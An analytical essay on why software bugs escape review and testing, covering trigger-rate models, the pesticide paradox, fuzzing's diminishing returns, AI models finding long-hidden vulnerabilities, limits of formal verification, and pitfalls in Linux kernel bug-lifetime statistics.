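A bug surfaces sooner when more machines run the program, because their years of use add up. If 10,000 customers each run a program all year, a bug that causes one failure per 5,000 years of use on average will cause about two failures a year and has an 86% chance of surfacing in the first year. If the program has ten customers, the average wait for the first failure is 500 years.

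Suppose the table describes the mix of bugs at release, and the developers fix each bug after its first failure. Applying e^(−λt) to each class gives the following results.

| Total years of use | Bugs found | Fall in failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 62% |
| 100 | 19% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 98% |

A program can become much more reliable while most of its bugs remain, because the few bugs found early cause most of the failures.

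The same calculation only partly supports the *k*/*t* law, under which the failure rate falls tenfold each time total use rises tenfold. The calculated rate falls about threefold between 10 and 100 years of use and about fivefold between 100 and 1,000. The law also requires roughly equal numbers of bugs in each class of the first table, but at the frequent end the number roughly doubles from one class to the next, and it begins to level off only among the rarest bugs. Brady and colleagues acknowledge this change but still consider the data a good match. The data support a very wide spread of trigger rates, but the exact law seems to fit only the rarest bugs.

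### Whether missed errors are rarely triggered

All of this concerns errors that survive *use*. Errors that survive *review* will also surface late only if reviewers tend to miss the ones that are rarely triggered.

This follows automatically if the review consists of tests that imitate real use. When testers run a program for the equivalent of *T* days of ordinary use and notice every failure, they detect an error with trigger rate λ with probability 1 − e^(−λT), which rises with λ. In the example based on Vaupel and Yashin, 50 days of such testing would leave 4 frequent errors and 12 rare ones, just as 50 days of use would.

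Readers look for mistakes in the text, which often gives little indication of how frequently a mistake will cause a failure. Cobb and Mills similarly say that coverage tests, which aim to run every path through a program instead of imitating its users, are as likely to find a rare failure as a frequent one. They were arguing for tests based on use and did not measure this, but the claim is plausible because coverage tests count each path equally, however often users take it.

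The next table compares three reviews of the same 100 errors, each of which leaves about 16.

| Review | Frequent errors left | Rare errors left | Survivors still hidden after 50 days of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests equivalent to 50 days of use | 4 | 12 | 47% |
| Readers who find both kinds equally often | 13 | 3 | 16% |
| Readers who find rare errors more often | 15 | 1 | 8% |

Without review, 16% of the errors would still be hidden after 50 days of use. The second review doesn't change that percentage. The third lowers it, so the errors its readers miss surface sooner than average.

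A race condition can be visible in the code yet rarely cause a failure. Suppose two parts of a program keep a shared count. Each reads the current number, adds one and writes the result back. If both read the number before either writes, one of the additions is lost. If each part does this about once a minute, at random, and the update takes a millionth of a second, they will collide about once in 57 years on a single machine. A reader can find the bug in minutes by noticing that nothing prevents the overlap. Such defects were common among those that Chromium OS reviewers caught and scarce among those they missed, yet in the Linux kernel they often stay hidden for years.

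An error that survives review can also surface immediately, as one did on the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket on 4 June 1996. The rocket's guidance software, which engineers had reused from Ariane 4, converted a value related to horizontal speed into a whole number that could not exceed 32,767. The programmers had left the conversion unprotected because the value never got that high on Ariane 4, where the error was harmless for years. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster, and the conversion failed less than a minute into the flight. The guidance system shut down and the rocket was lost. Someone reading the program alongside its specification had little chance of spotting the error, because the specification did not include the new rocket's flight path.

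There is little direct evidence on how often reviewers miss errors with low trigger rates, because researchers seldom measure both trigger rate and detection in review for the same errors. The railway signalling experiment provides a rough check, if testers' success at finding a fault can stand in for its trigger rate. The faults that readers tended to miss were slightly harder than average for testers to find in one program and easier in the other. The experiment had too few faults to be conclusive, but it gives no reason to expect a dependable link between a low trigger rate and being missed in review.

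By the covariance formula, errors that survive review are more likely than the original errors to stay hidden for a further time *t* exactly when detection probability *p* and the survival probability e^(−λt) have a negative covariance. In other words, reviewers must tend to miss the errors that are most likely to stay hidden in use.

Software often meets this condition because teams test it as well as read it, and their tests at least partly resemble real use. Testing removes many of the errors that cause frequent failures, including those that readers missed. Tests based on the wrong kind of use do not give this protection, as with Ariane 5, and many documents go through no equivalent of testing. For example, several proofreaders can miss a wrong bank account number on a company's invoices, and the first customer who pays will send the money to the wrong place.

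## The pesticide paradox in software testing

Testers often notice that a method that once found many bugs finds fewer and fewer. They call this the pesticide paradox, after a passage in the second edition of Boris Beizer's *Software Testing Techniques* (1990). Beizer's first law is that any method of preventing or finding bugs "leaves a residue of subtler bugs against which those methods are ineffectual". His second law is that software and its bugs grow more complex, up to the limit of what people can manage.

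If only the first law held, software would still improve with every method a team tried. Beizer added the second because teams offset that improvement by building something more complicated once they have the familiar bugs under control.

### Three claims under one name

Beizer's first law describes a selection effect. A testing method removes the bugs it can find, so the bugs that remain are mostly ones it rarely or never finds. They are "subtler" only in the sense that they are hard to find with that method.

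Most testers learn the pesticide paradox as a point about repetition. Selvam (2025) credits Beizer with saying that the same tests, if repeated, will eventually find no new bugs, and adds that software can become "immune" to them. This is also selection, in an extreme form, because an identical automated test finds nothing new after its first run until somebody changes the code.

Beizer himself gives a different explanation for why test suites become less effective. Programmers who hear about their bugs change their habits to avoid repeating them, and the better the feedback, the sooner the tests stop finding anything. The tests find fewer bugs because programmers have adapted and put fewer bugs of that kind into the code, whereas selection only affects which bugs remain after testing.

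The 100-error document from earlier, with 80 easy errors and 20 hard ones, shows the difference. Suppose its writers learn from the review and make only 40 easy errors in their next document, but still make 20 hard ones. The same reviewer now finds 38 of the 60 errors, or 63%, compared with 74% the first time. Fewer errors remain after the second review, 22 instead of 26, even though the review seems less effective.

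Suppose the authors then write a more complicated document and make 40 errors of each kind. The reviewer finds half of the 80 errors and leaves 40, of which 36 are hard. More hard errors remain than before, as Beizer's second law predicts, but only because the authors made more of them.

A falling catch rate could come from selection, adaptation or both. To tell them apart, a team would need to know how many errors of each kind its programmers made before any check, but few teams record the mistakes that programmers fix on their own.

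ISTQB now lists the idea as the fifth of its seven testing principles, under the heading "Tests wear out". The heading is close to Beizer's phrase, and the syllabus cites his 1990 book, but it attributes the effect to repeating the same tests. ISTQB advises testers to change their tests and test data or write new tests, except for automated regression tests, which teams rerun in case a change has broken something. A regression test that has passed for years may still be worth running, because an old test can be very good at catching a new error.

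The comparison between software bugs and insects is weak. A pesticide kills the susceptible insects, and the survivors breed and pass on their resistance. After some generations, a field may have as many insects as before, nearly all resistant. The killing resembles testing, but bugs that survive a test do not breed, and surviving does not make them harder to detect. *Is there a Pesticide paradox in testing?* (2011), a blog post by a software tester, points out that ecologists use a similar name for a different effect, in which spraying increases the number of pests by upsetting the balance with their predators. Rerunning a test does not create bugs in this way.

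Software has one loose equivalent of breeding. Programmers often copy existing code, along with any unnoticed bugs in it. But this would happen even if nobody tested anything.

### How fuzzing runs dry

The best measurements of how a testing method finds fewer new bugs over time come from fuzzing. A fuzzer generates huge numbers of inputs, feeds them to a program and checks for crashes. Most modern fuzzers are coverage-guided, meaning that when an input reaches code no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer keeps it and tries variations on it.

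In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) studied two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. With twice as many machines, the fuzzers found the same bugs in half the time, but finding more bugs in a given time required multiplying the number of machines for each additional bug. If each one requires twice as many machines, ten more bugs require 1,024 times as many.

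Böhme and Falk imagine that Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines, so it runs 2.5 million for a month and finds five critical bugs. After Google fixes them, an attacker with 250 million machines would find at most five more in a month.

A wide spread of trigger rates would explain this pattern, as Brady and colleagues argued for large programs.

The evidence about bugs is weaker than the number of programs suggests. Böhme and Falk simulated adding machines by recording ordinary fuzzing runs and rescaling the times, as if the inputs had come faster. Only 25 of the programs came from a benchmark with known vulnerabilities. For the others, they measured crashes or how much code the fuzzer had reached, and these mostly followed the same pattern.

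Google's OSS-Fuzz service has fuzzed open-source projects in short, regular sessions for several years. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry et al., 2025) analysed about 1.12 million of these sessions from 878 projects.

| Session | Share of projects in which the fuzzer found a bug |
|---|---|
| 1st | 36% |
| 2nd | 20% |
| 26th | 4.9% |
| Later sessions, up to the 2,263rd | 2.19% (median) |

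The rate drops quickly and then stays nearly level for thousands of sessions. New code probably explains most of this plateau. *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (2025) cites Zhu and Böhme's finding that, after the initial burst, about 77% of the new bugs OSS-Fuzz discovered came from recent changes, so those bugs had not survived years of fuzzing. If the same percentage applies to the sessions in the table, fuzzers find an older bug in only about one in 200 later sessions.

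Shirai and colleagues also compared each fuzzing session's code coverage with the previous coverage. Coverage had changed in about 80% of the sessions that found a bug and in 39% of those that did not, so the odds of finding a bug were about six times higher when coverage changed than when it stayed the same. Coverage often fell, which they attribute to large changes to the code.

Software can also outgrow its tests. In the encryption library mbedtls, the amount of code rose steadily over 2,247 coverage reports, while the number of lines the fuzzers ran hardly changed. The untested part grew, as Beizer's second law would suggest, although the fuzzers had not become worse.

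Running more fuzzing sessions is an inefficient way to find the remaining bugs. *Raise or Check?* (2026) simulated several strategies for deciding when a project should get extra fuzzing. Even the most efficient one needed about 92 extra sessions for each vulnerability it found.

People's rate of finding bugs seems to fall more slowly than that of simple fuzzers. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) describes the discovery rate as inversely proportional to time raised to a power, α. For the simplest fuzzers, which alter inputs at random without feedback, α was between 2 and 4. For all the people who reported bugs to a bug bounty programme, taken together, α was about 0.4. When the time spent increases tenfold, the fuzzers' discovery rate falls by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, while the bug hunters' combined rate falls by a factor of about 2.5.

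The two groups differ in more than skill. Having hundreds of people with different habits look for bugs is probably more like trying a series of new methods than repeating one, and the software may well have changed while they were looking. An α of 0.4 also can't hold indefinitely, because it implies an unlimited supply of bugs.

### Bugs that fuzzing could not reach

Some bugs survive years of fuzzing because the fuzzer never runs the code they are in. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes 29 vulnerabilities that its author, a member of the company's security team, found in the media software GStreamer in December 2024. OSS-Fuzz had been testing GStreamer for seven years, but with only two active fuzzers, compared with 139 for the encryption library OpenSSL. Those two fuzzers covered about 19% of GStreamer's code.

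In another case, fuzzers covered about 60% of Poppler, a library for reading PDF files. But a document viewer that uses Poppler also came with a library for DjVu, a format for scanned documents that has become much less common. OSS-Fuzz did not test the DjVu library at all, and the author found a critical vulnerability in it. Bugs can survive this way without being subtle. The developers may have thought their projects were safer than they were because they knew Google was fuzzing them.

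Other bugs survive in code that fuzzers run all the time. GitHub gives the example of a small web server with a function that divides by zero if one number in a request is 4,312. The fuzzer ran the function 1,910 times without finding the bug, but a coverage report would still mark the line as tested. If about 4.3 billion values were equally likely, the chance of trying 4,312 in 1,910 attempts would be about 1 in 2.2 million.

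One remedy is to reward the fuzzer for trying new values as well as for reaching new lines of code. The tester divides a numeric variable's range into intervals, and the fuzzer treats each new interval it reaches like a new line. This makes bugs that depend on that variable more likely to be found. Doing this for every numeric variable in a program would create too many cases, so someone has to choose which variables to include.

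Some bugs have no chance of being detected because of the fuzzer's settings. The fuzzer AFL limits inputs to about a megabyte, but a bug in the library libxml2 appears only with an input of more than two gigabytes. Fuzzers also typically give each input between 1 and 10 milliseconds, but GitHub describes a bug in Poppler that took 12 hours to trigger. Extra machines would not help with either bug unless somebody changed the limits. For such cases, the author recommends other methods, including reading the code.

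### A new method on old code

If the remaining bugs are hard to find only with the methods already in use, a sufficiently different method should find many of them at once. This happened when projects first joined OSS-Fuzz, and again in 2026, when AI models began searching code that people and fuzzers had checked for years.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of an AI model that Anthropic announced in April. The researchers told the model to look for a security vulnerability in a program and left it to work alone. It read the code, guessed what might be wrong and ran the program to check.

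One of the bugs it found had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years and let an outsider crash a machine over the network. It depended on two mistakes in the code that tracks which data has arrived. The first was a missing check that was usually harmless, and the second mattered only if a number was both below one limit and above a higher one. That looks impossible, but it can happen because values that are very far apart wrap round, like the sum in the binary search bug, and the comparison gives the wrong answer. A reader who noticed only one of the mistakes could reasonably have dismissed it.

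Another bug had existed for 16 years in FFmpeg, a library that many programs use to play video. In the affected video format, each frame consists of one or more slices. FFmpeg numbers the slices from zero and keeps a table showing which slice each small block of the picture belongs to. In that table, 65,535 means "no slice here yet".

FFmpeg marks empty positions with a number that no real slice gets in ordinary video, which has only a few slices per frame. In a frame with 65,536 slices, the last slice gets that number. FFmpeg then treats an empty position as part of that slice, writes data in the wrong place and crashes.

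Random testing had almost no chance of producing such a frame. Coverage did little to steer the fuzzers toward adding more slices, because a frame with fifty slices runs much the same code as a frame with five. A reader could find the bug by asking what happens when the slice number gets very large, the same kind of question that exposes the binary search bug.

When Anthropic announced the model, it said that automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the bug. This is the number of times the line ran, not the number of tests, since a single test can run the same line many times. If none of those runs involved a frame with enough slices to trigger the bug, they were no more informative about it than a single run.

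Carlini and colleagues did not consider the FFmpeg bug critical and thought it would be hard to use in an attack.

### How many old bugs the models found

Early in 2026, Mozilla scanned its Firefox browser with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model and fixed 22 security bugs. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) quotes an Anthropic employee who said that researchers had studied the code for decades and fuzzed it continuously. Mozilla then tried an early version of Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, which led to 271 more fixes in Firefox 150, according to a statement in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026).

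The Decoder reports that some of the 271 bugs were up to 20 years old. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, up from a previous record of 76 in March. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), only months earlier open-source developers had mostly known AI bug reports as plausible-looking rubbish that took a lot of time to check.

The second scan found 12 times as many bugs as the first, but a similar share were high severity. Axios reports that 14 of the first 22 were high severity (64%), and PPC Land reports that 180 of the second scan's 271 were (66%). These figures don't suggest that the bugs the first model missed were more or less harmful than the ones it found.

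The two scans do not show whether AI models run out of new bugs to find, as fuzzers do, because Mozilla changed the model between them and may also have searched more thoroughly the second time. Testing this would require the same model to scan the same version of Firefox again with the same effort. The number of bugs it found that its first scan had missed would show how quickly new discoveries were declining.

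Carlini and colleagues made a more controlled comparison between models. They ran each model once on roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand projects from the OSS-Fuzz collection, and graded the worst crash it could cause on a five-point scale. Opus 4.6 and its smaller relative Sonnet 4.6 each caused around 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest grades. Mythos Preview caused 595 such crashes and also took full control of ten programs, which neither of the others did. Fuzzers had already searched this code, so Mythos Preview reached many more of the bugs that fuzzing had missed than the other two models did.

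The researchers also gave each copy of the model a different file to concentrate on, partly to avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old bug. The run that found that bug cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

The results do not show why so many bugs had survived. Carlini and colleagues argue that almost all the trivial bugs in such closely examined software are gone, so the remaining bugs are hard to find "almost by definition". Mozilla's account points to a shortage of experts' time. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes the company as saying that an elite human researcher could have found every bug the company had seen.

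Both explanations can be true, because an ordinary code review may be very unlikely to catch a bug that an elite researcher would find in a day of reading. But if the bugs survived because expert attention was scarce, a cheap supply of it should clear most of the backlog, whereas if they were difficult even for experts, a stronger model may keep finding more.

The Next Web quotes Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, as calling the defects "finite" and saying that defenders can "finally find them all". Any one version of Firefox does have a finite number of bugs, but to find them all, Mozilla would need methods that together can detect every one. The 271 bugs found by one model provide little information about the bugs it cannot detect. Mozilla's developers also keep adding code. The Decoder reports that Mozilla plans to have its AI system check every new change, which should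 keep out some new bugs.

The effect has spread beyond Firefox. Carlini and colleagues reported thousands more vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in other software, although most of these ratings were the model's own. Professional reviewers checked 198 of the reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. Anthropic later said that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had included more than five times as many patches as usual. Such a sudden rise after a new method arrives suggests that many of the bugs were already there, since programmers are unlikely to have started making five times as many mistakes.

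### What a proof leaves behind

Formal verification comes closest to escaping Beizer's first law. Somebody writes a precise specification of what a program must do and a mathematical proof that the program does it for every input the specification covers, not just for tested examples. A computer checks each step of the proof. If the specification rules out a kind of error and the proof covers the relevant code, that code cannot contain such an error, however rarely it would have shown up in use.

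The errors that remain after a program is proved correct are in the proof's assumptions. The proof that accompanied binary search in *Programming Pearls* assumed that integers could be arbitrarily large. The specification of Ariane 5's guidance software left out the rocket's flight path, so even a proof that the software met its specification would not have saved the rocket.

A proof may also cover only part of a system. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) mentions a theft of $31 million from the blockchain platform Ethereum in July 2017. Researchers had formally verified that the protocol, the set of rules for exchanging messages, was cryptographically sound, but the thief used a mistake in a program that implemented the protocol.

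*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs. Eleven were in unproved code that connected the proved part to things such as the network and the disk, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. None were found in the protocols that the proofs covered. The proofs had apparently kept bugs out of the protocols, and the bugs that remained were concentrated where the proofs relied on assumptions about the rest of the system.

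Programming languages that prevent memory errors have a similar weak point. Rust, for example, normally stops a program from reading or writing memory it should not touch, but programmers can turn off this protection for a section of code by marking it "unsafe". Virtual machine managers need such sections because they have to communicate directly with hardware. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a memory error in an unsafe section of one such manager, which was written in a memory-safe language. Anyone looking for memory errors in such a program can start with the unsafe sections.

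Until recently, writing proofs took too much work to be practical for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem on the project. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs that would have made the property false.

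Errors could still exist outside the limits of the proofs. For a library for RISC-V chips, for instance, the proofs establish that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. They do not rule out errors that occur only when several parts of a program run at once, wrong answers that do not cause a crash, or errors on larger inputs. The binary search and FFmpeg bugs both needed unusually large inputs, so a correct proof with a smaller maximum input size could still have missed them.

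Even a proof without such limits could not establish that the specification is right. According to ISTQB's seventh principle, a team can test every requirement, fix every defect it finds and still deliver a system that does not meet its users' needs. If a shop promises customers a discount from their second order, but its specification starts the discount at the third, a program can be proved to meet the specification and still overcharge every returning customer for their second order.

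## What escape counts and detection times can and cannot show

A team can judge its review by how many errors surfaced after release and how long each one took to find. These figures are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Longer detection times, for example, can result from either better or worse review.

### Why latency can rise when review improves

Take the 100 errors again, 80 easy for reviewers to find and 20 hard. Suppose that any easy errors the reviewers miss surface after 1 month of use, and any hard ones after 30. (The trigger-rate model showed that errors reviewers find hard do not always surface late, but here they do.)

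After one team gives its reviewers a checklist, they catch 90% of the easy errors instead of 50%, but still catch 10% of the hard ones. Another team loses its specialist, and its reviewers then catch 10% of the hard errors instead of 50%, but still catch 90% of the easy ones.

| | Easy escapes | Hard escapes | All escapes | Mean latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving team, before | 40 | 18 | 58 | 10 months |
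| Improving team, after | 8 | 18 | 26 | 21 months |
| Worsening team, before | 8 | 10 | 18 | 17 months |
| Worsening team, after | 8 | 18 | 26 | 21 months |

Both teams end up with a mean latency of 21 months. The improving team's mean has doubled because its reviewers now catch most of the errors that used to surface quickly. The median is even more misleading, since it rises from 1 month to 30 in the improving team and stays at 30 in the worsening one.

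The escape count moves in the right direction for both teams only because the same 100 errors go into review each time. If the improving team also wrote a little over twice as much code, it would be back to 58 escapes.

Vaupel and Yashin describe several such cases under the heading "Apparent failures of success". In one, half of a population is frail and the other half robust, and doctors halve everybody's death rate before the age of 24. More frail people then reach that age, so in this example their share of the survivors rises from 27% to 38%, and the death rate just after 24 rises from about 51 to 57 per thousand a year. Doctors who treat older people seem to have become less successful, although no patient's prospects have got worse. The average has changed because the older group now includes more frail people. Better review also changes the average by changing the makeup of a group,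 in this case by keeping easy errors out of the escapes.

Vaupel and Yashin warn that randomised experiments do not prevent this. If a team randomly assigned half of its code changes to the old review and half to the improved one, the escapes from the improved review would still take longer to surface. But the two halves would start with similar errors, so the team could safely compare the number of escapes.

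### Errors that have not surfaced yet

The full escape counts are available only after 30 months. A year after release, the hard-to-detect escapes are still undetected, so each team has to judge its review by the easily detected ones.

| | Caught in review | Surfaced within a year | Apparent share caught | True share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving team, before | 42 | 40 | 51% | 42% |
| Worsening team, before | 82 | 8 | 91% | 82% |
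| Either team, after | 74 | 8 | 90% | 74% |

Review looks better than it was in every row because the counts omit errors that nobody has found yet, a problem called censoring. The worsening team also has almost no sign that anything is wrong. Its apparent catch rate falls by one percentage point while its true rate falls by eight, and the mean latency of the errors it knows about stays at 1 month.

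Medical researchers have a standard way to allow for censoring, which Vaupel and Yashin illustrate with a vaccine that protects only some of the animals that receive it. The researchers calculate how likely each animal that fell ill was to do so when it did, and how likely each animal still healthy at the end of the study was to stay healthy that long. They then choose the share of protected animals that makes all the observations together most likely. This works because they know how many animals are still healthy, whereas a software team does not know how many errors are still hidden and has to assume something about the total, as it does with capture-recapture.

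Waiting longer does not fully solve the problem, because some errors are never found. The Shape of Code's *Lifetime of coding mistakes in the Linux kernel* (2025) notes that many mistakes disappear when developers delete or rewrite the code that contains them. Review missed these errors too, but escape counts never include them.

Escape counts also depend on how hard people look for errors. Firefox security fixes jumped in April 2026 because of a new AI search of old code, so the jump is little evidence of how well Mozilla's reviewers were working that spring.

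### How long bugs last in the Linux kernel

The largest collections of detection times come from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. When developers fix a bug, they often add a "Fixes" tag that identifies the commit (a recorded change) that introduced it. The time between that commit and the fix is the bug's lifetime, which is slightly longer than its detection latency because it includes the time between discovery and repair.

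Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, collected 125,183 such pairs. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, studied only security vulnerabilities, in Linux and ten other projects. When they did not know which commit had introduced a vulnerability, they estimated the commit's date from the history of the surrounding lines. Chou, Yang and colleagues (2001), in *An Empirical Study of Operating Systems Errors*, ran twelve automatic checks on 21 versions of the kernel from a seven-year period and noted when each bug appeared and disappeared.

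| Study | Kernel bugs | Mean lifetime | Median lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chou and colleagues | About 1,000 that automatic checks can find | 1.8 years | |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | Up to 1,473 security vulnerabilities | 4.7 years | 3.7 years |
| Qu, all fixes | 125,183 with a tag | 2.1 years | 0.7 years |
| Qu, fixes from 2025 only | 9,876 with a tag | 2.8 years | 1.0 year |

The means differ so much largely because the studies cover different bugs. Chou and colleagues looked for simple mistakes, such as using memory after freeing it. Their method included bugs that nobody had reported, which is an advantage because, as they point out, bug reports contain too many errors from places where skilled developers happened to look. But the versions they checked were about four months apart on average, so they missed bugs that were introduced and removed between versions, which makes their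 mean too high. Alexopoulos and colleagues counted only vulnerabilities with an official public identifier. Bugs that developers fix before a release often never get one, so many of the shortest lifetimes are missing.

Qu's two means differ even though they come from the same project and method. Qu considers the 2025 figure biased because that year's fixes included many very old bugs. In networking code, the mean was 5.2 years for 2025 fixes and 2.9 years for all fixes, but in graphics code it was 1.4 years for both.

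The figure for all fixes is also biased. The kernel's current version history starts in April 2005, so a bug fixed in 2014 can have a recorded lifetime of at most nine years, while one fixed in 2025 can have twenty. Qu's longest-lived bug has a recorded lifetime of 20.7 years, almost exactly the length of the record, so it may well be older. Many bugs seem to predate the record. A table in LWN's *Bugs fixed and introduced in each kernel release* shows 368 tags pointing to just 11 commits in the first version on record, presumably because tags for older bugs point to the commit that imported the existing code.

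This limit also makes trends harder to interpret. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the average lifetime of the kernel vulnerabilities fixed each year rose by about 155 days a year between 2011 and 2020. They give an optimistic explanation, that developers are creating fewer vulnerabilities and working through a backlog of old ones, and a pessimistic one, that developers create them as fast as ever while the code gets older. They favour the pessimistic one because the distribution of lifetimes kept its shape while its mean rose.

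But part of the rise could come from the record getting longer. Suppose developers had introduced vulnerabilities at a steady rate since 2005, and each had the same chance of being discovered at any time, with a true mean lifetime of six years. The recorded mean lifetime would still rise by roughly 90 days a year, from about 2.5 years for vulnerabilities fixed in 2011 to 4.7 years for those fixed in 2020.

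Alexopoulos and colleagues expected average lifetime to rise sharply as modern fuzzing tools found old bugs, and then to fall. They saw neither change among the kernel's memory-related vulnerabilities. One possible reason is that testers kept finding new ways to fuzz, and so kept finding very old bugs. A team that adopts a better tool should therefore expect its latency figures to get worse at first, and they may stay worse for years.

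### What the spread of lifetimes suggests

If every kernel bug had the same constant chance of discovery, a mean lifetime of 2.1 years would imply that developers fix 38% of bugs within a year and that 0.9% last more than ten. In Qu's data, the figures are 57% and 4.2%, so there are more short and long lifetimes than a single discovery rate would produce. The trigger-rate model predicts this pattern when some bugs are much easier to find than others.

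Alexopoulos and colleagues, however, found that a single rate fits vulnerability lifetimes well up to about 5,000 days. Their data may fit better because it lacks many quickly fixed bugs. Qu's result is better evidence of a wide spread across kernel bugs in general, although that spread could also come from differences in how much people use and test each part of the kernel.

The studies also disagree about race conditions. In Qu's data, these had the longest mean lifetime, 5.1 years, compared with 2.2 years for bugs that use a null pointer. Alexopoulos and colleagues found no significant difference in lifetime between types of vulnerability within Linux. They did find differences when they pooled all eleven projects, but attribute them to some types being more common in projects where every type lasts longer.

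Qu identified bug types by searching for keywords in the developers' descriptions. The listed types cover about 13% of the bugs, and each has a mean above the overall 2.1 years, so bugs with such descriptions are older on average than the rest. Race conditions may well take longer to find, since they show up only when the timing is right, but their 5.1-year figure also partly reflects which bugs developers described using those keywords.

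One of the oldest bugs in Qu's data dates from August 2006, when a developer repaired a fault that could freeze part of the networking code. The repair introduced a memory leak, which another developer fixed in August 2025. To reproduce the leak, that developer had to run a test script in a loop for about 20 minutes. The bug's long lifetime raises the average for fixes made in 2025, but it reflects what reviewers missed in 2006.

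Judging people by detection times is also risky. Pebblebed's *Who Writes the Bugs?*, a follow-up to Qu's analysis, ranks the kernel's most active bug fixers and calls one of them "extraordinary" for fixing 1,242 bugs with an average lifetime of half a year. That is a lot of fixes, but the short average may only mean that this person worked on code where bugs surface quickly. Someone who spent a year finding bugs from 2006 would do badly on this measure.

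### Whether developers now find bugs faster

Qu also grouped the bugs by the year developers introduced them. Of those from 2010, 0% were fixed within a year, compared with 31% for 2014, 54% for 2018 and 69% for 2022. Qu acknowledges that censoring makes mean lifetimes misleading for recent years, but treats the rise in these percentages as real progress. He suggests that fuzzers and other new tools explain it.

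The figure for 2010 is an artefact. LWN's table shows no Fixes tags in any kernel version up to 2.6.37, which came out in January 2011. According to The Shape of Code, developers began logging the origins of bugs in 2013. Keller (2014), a patch to the kernel's *Documentation/SubmittingPatches* that circulated in July 2014, still calls the tag "new". Developers may have fixed many of the 2010 bugs within a year, but they had no tag to record those fixes. Only bugs that lasted until the tag came into use could enter the data.

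Tagging habits probably lowered the 2014 figure too. According to Smackerel of Opinion (2019), a blog about Linux, the share of kernel commits with a tag rose steadily from late 2013 to almost 12.5% at the end of 2018. By 2022, kernel developers expected a tag on every bug fix (Corbet, 2022, *Bugs and fixes in the kernel history*). If developers fixed half of a year's bugs within twelve months and the other half later, but tagged only 20% of the early fixes and 60% of the later ones, the data would show 25% fixed within a year instead of 50%.

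By 2018 the tag was well established, but censoring affects the comparison with 2022. Qu collected the data in January 2026, so people had had about three and a half years to find a typical bug from 2022, and about seven and a half to find one from 2018. Bugs that nobody had found by then are missing from the total, which raises the percentage found within a year. If 22% of the known 2018 bugs took more than three and a half years to fix, leaving them out would raise the 2018 figure from 54% to 69%, the same as for 2022. A share of 22% is compatible with the mean lifetime of 1.7 years that Qu gives for 2018 bugs.

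Developers may really be finding bugs faster, and the new tools are a good reason to expect that, but these percentages cannot show how much faster. A fairer test would count only the bugs in each group that were fixed within three and a half years.

Even that would not remove differences between parts of the kernel. In an LWN comment titled *Fixes tags in networking*, error27 (2025) says that networking developers had to use the tags earlier than others. Many other groups now merge a quick fix into the original commit before it reaches the main kernel. The bug then never appears in the data, so those groups' average bug lifetimes look longer.

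### Measuring review with seeded errors

Seeding a document with errors lets a team measure a reviewer's catch rate without waiting for escapes to surface, but the rate applies to real errors only if the planted ones are equally hard to find. Suppose the team plants ten errors in the 100-error document, all like the easy ones, and the reviewer finds nine of them and 74 of the real errors. The team concludes that the reviewer catches 90% of errors and that about 8 real ones remain, when 26 do. Counting escapes for a year would give the same wrong answers, because both methods miss the hard errors.

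Bugs that escaped a team's earlier reviews are realistic ones to plant, but they are harder to find than average. If they have the same mix as the 26 escapes, the reviewer will find only 35% of them. The same person could score 35%, 74% or 90%, depending on how the errors were chosen. To choose the right mix, the team would have to know how many of its real errors are hard to find, which is part of what it wants to learn. It can still plant both easy and hard errors and report the catch rate for each.

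Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, found similar problems when testing AI code reviewers. Kwon planted a defect in each of eight files and had several versions of a review system check every file three times. Three of the versions found the defect in 14, 18 and 22 of 24 attempts. By a standard test, a gap as large as the one between 14 and 22 would arise by chance 1.7% of the time.

That test wrongly treats the 24 attempts as independent. In about two-thirds of cases, a version found a file's defect all three times or missed it all three times, so repeating the review added little information. When Kwon allowed for this, the probability rose to 6.25%, and none of the differences between versions was statistically significant. The first stage of review used identical instructions in all three versions, yet it found defects 14, 15 and 20 times. With only eight defects, an estimated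 catch rate of 74% could easily be 30 percentage points too high. A team that wants a more precise estimate needs to plant more errors rather than repeat the review on the same ones.

Kwon also used another AI model to judge whether the reviewers' comments were true, and tested it by mixing in invented comments at three levels of difficulty. The model rejected every one, so the difficulty level made no difference. Kwon concludes that "a seed calibrates only up to its own difficulty". In a harder test, Kwon made twelve true comments false with small changes, and the model rejected all of these too. With only twelve comments, though, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 25%.

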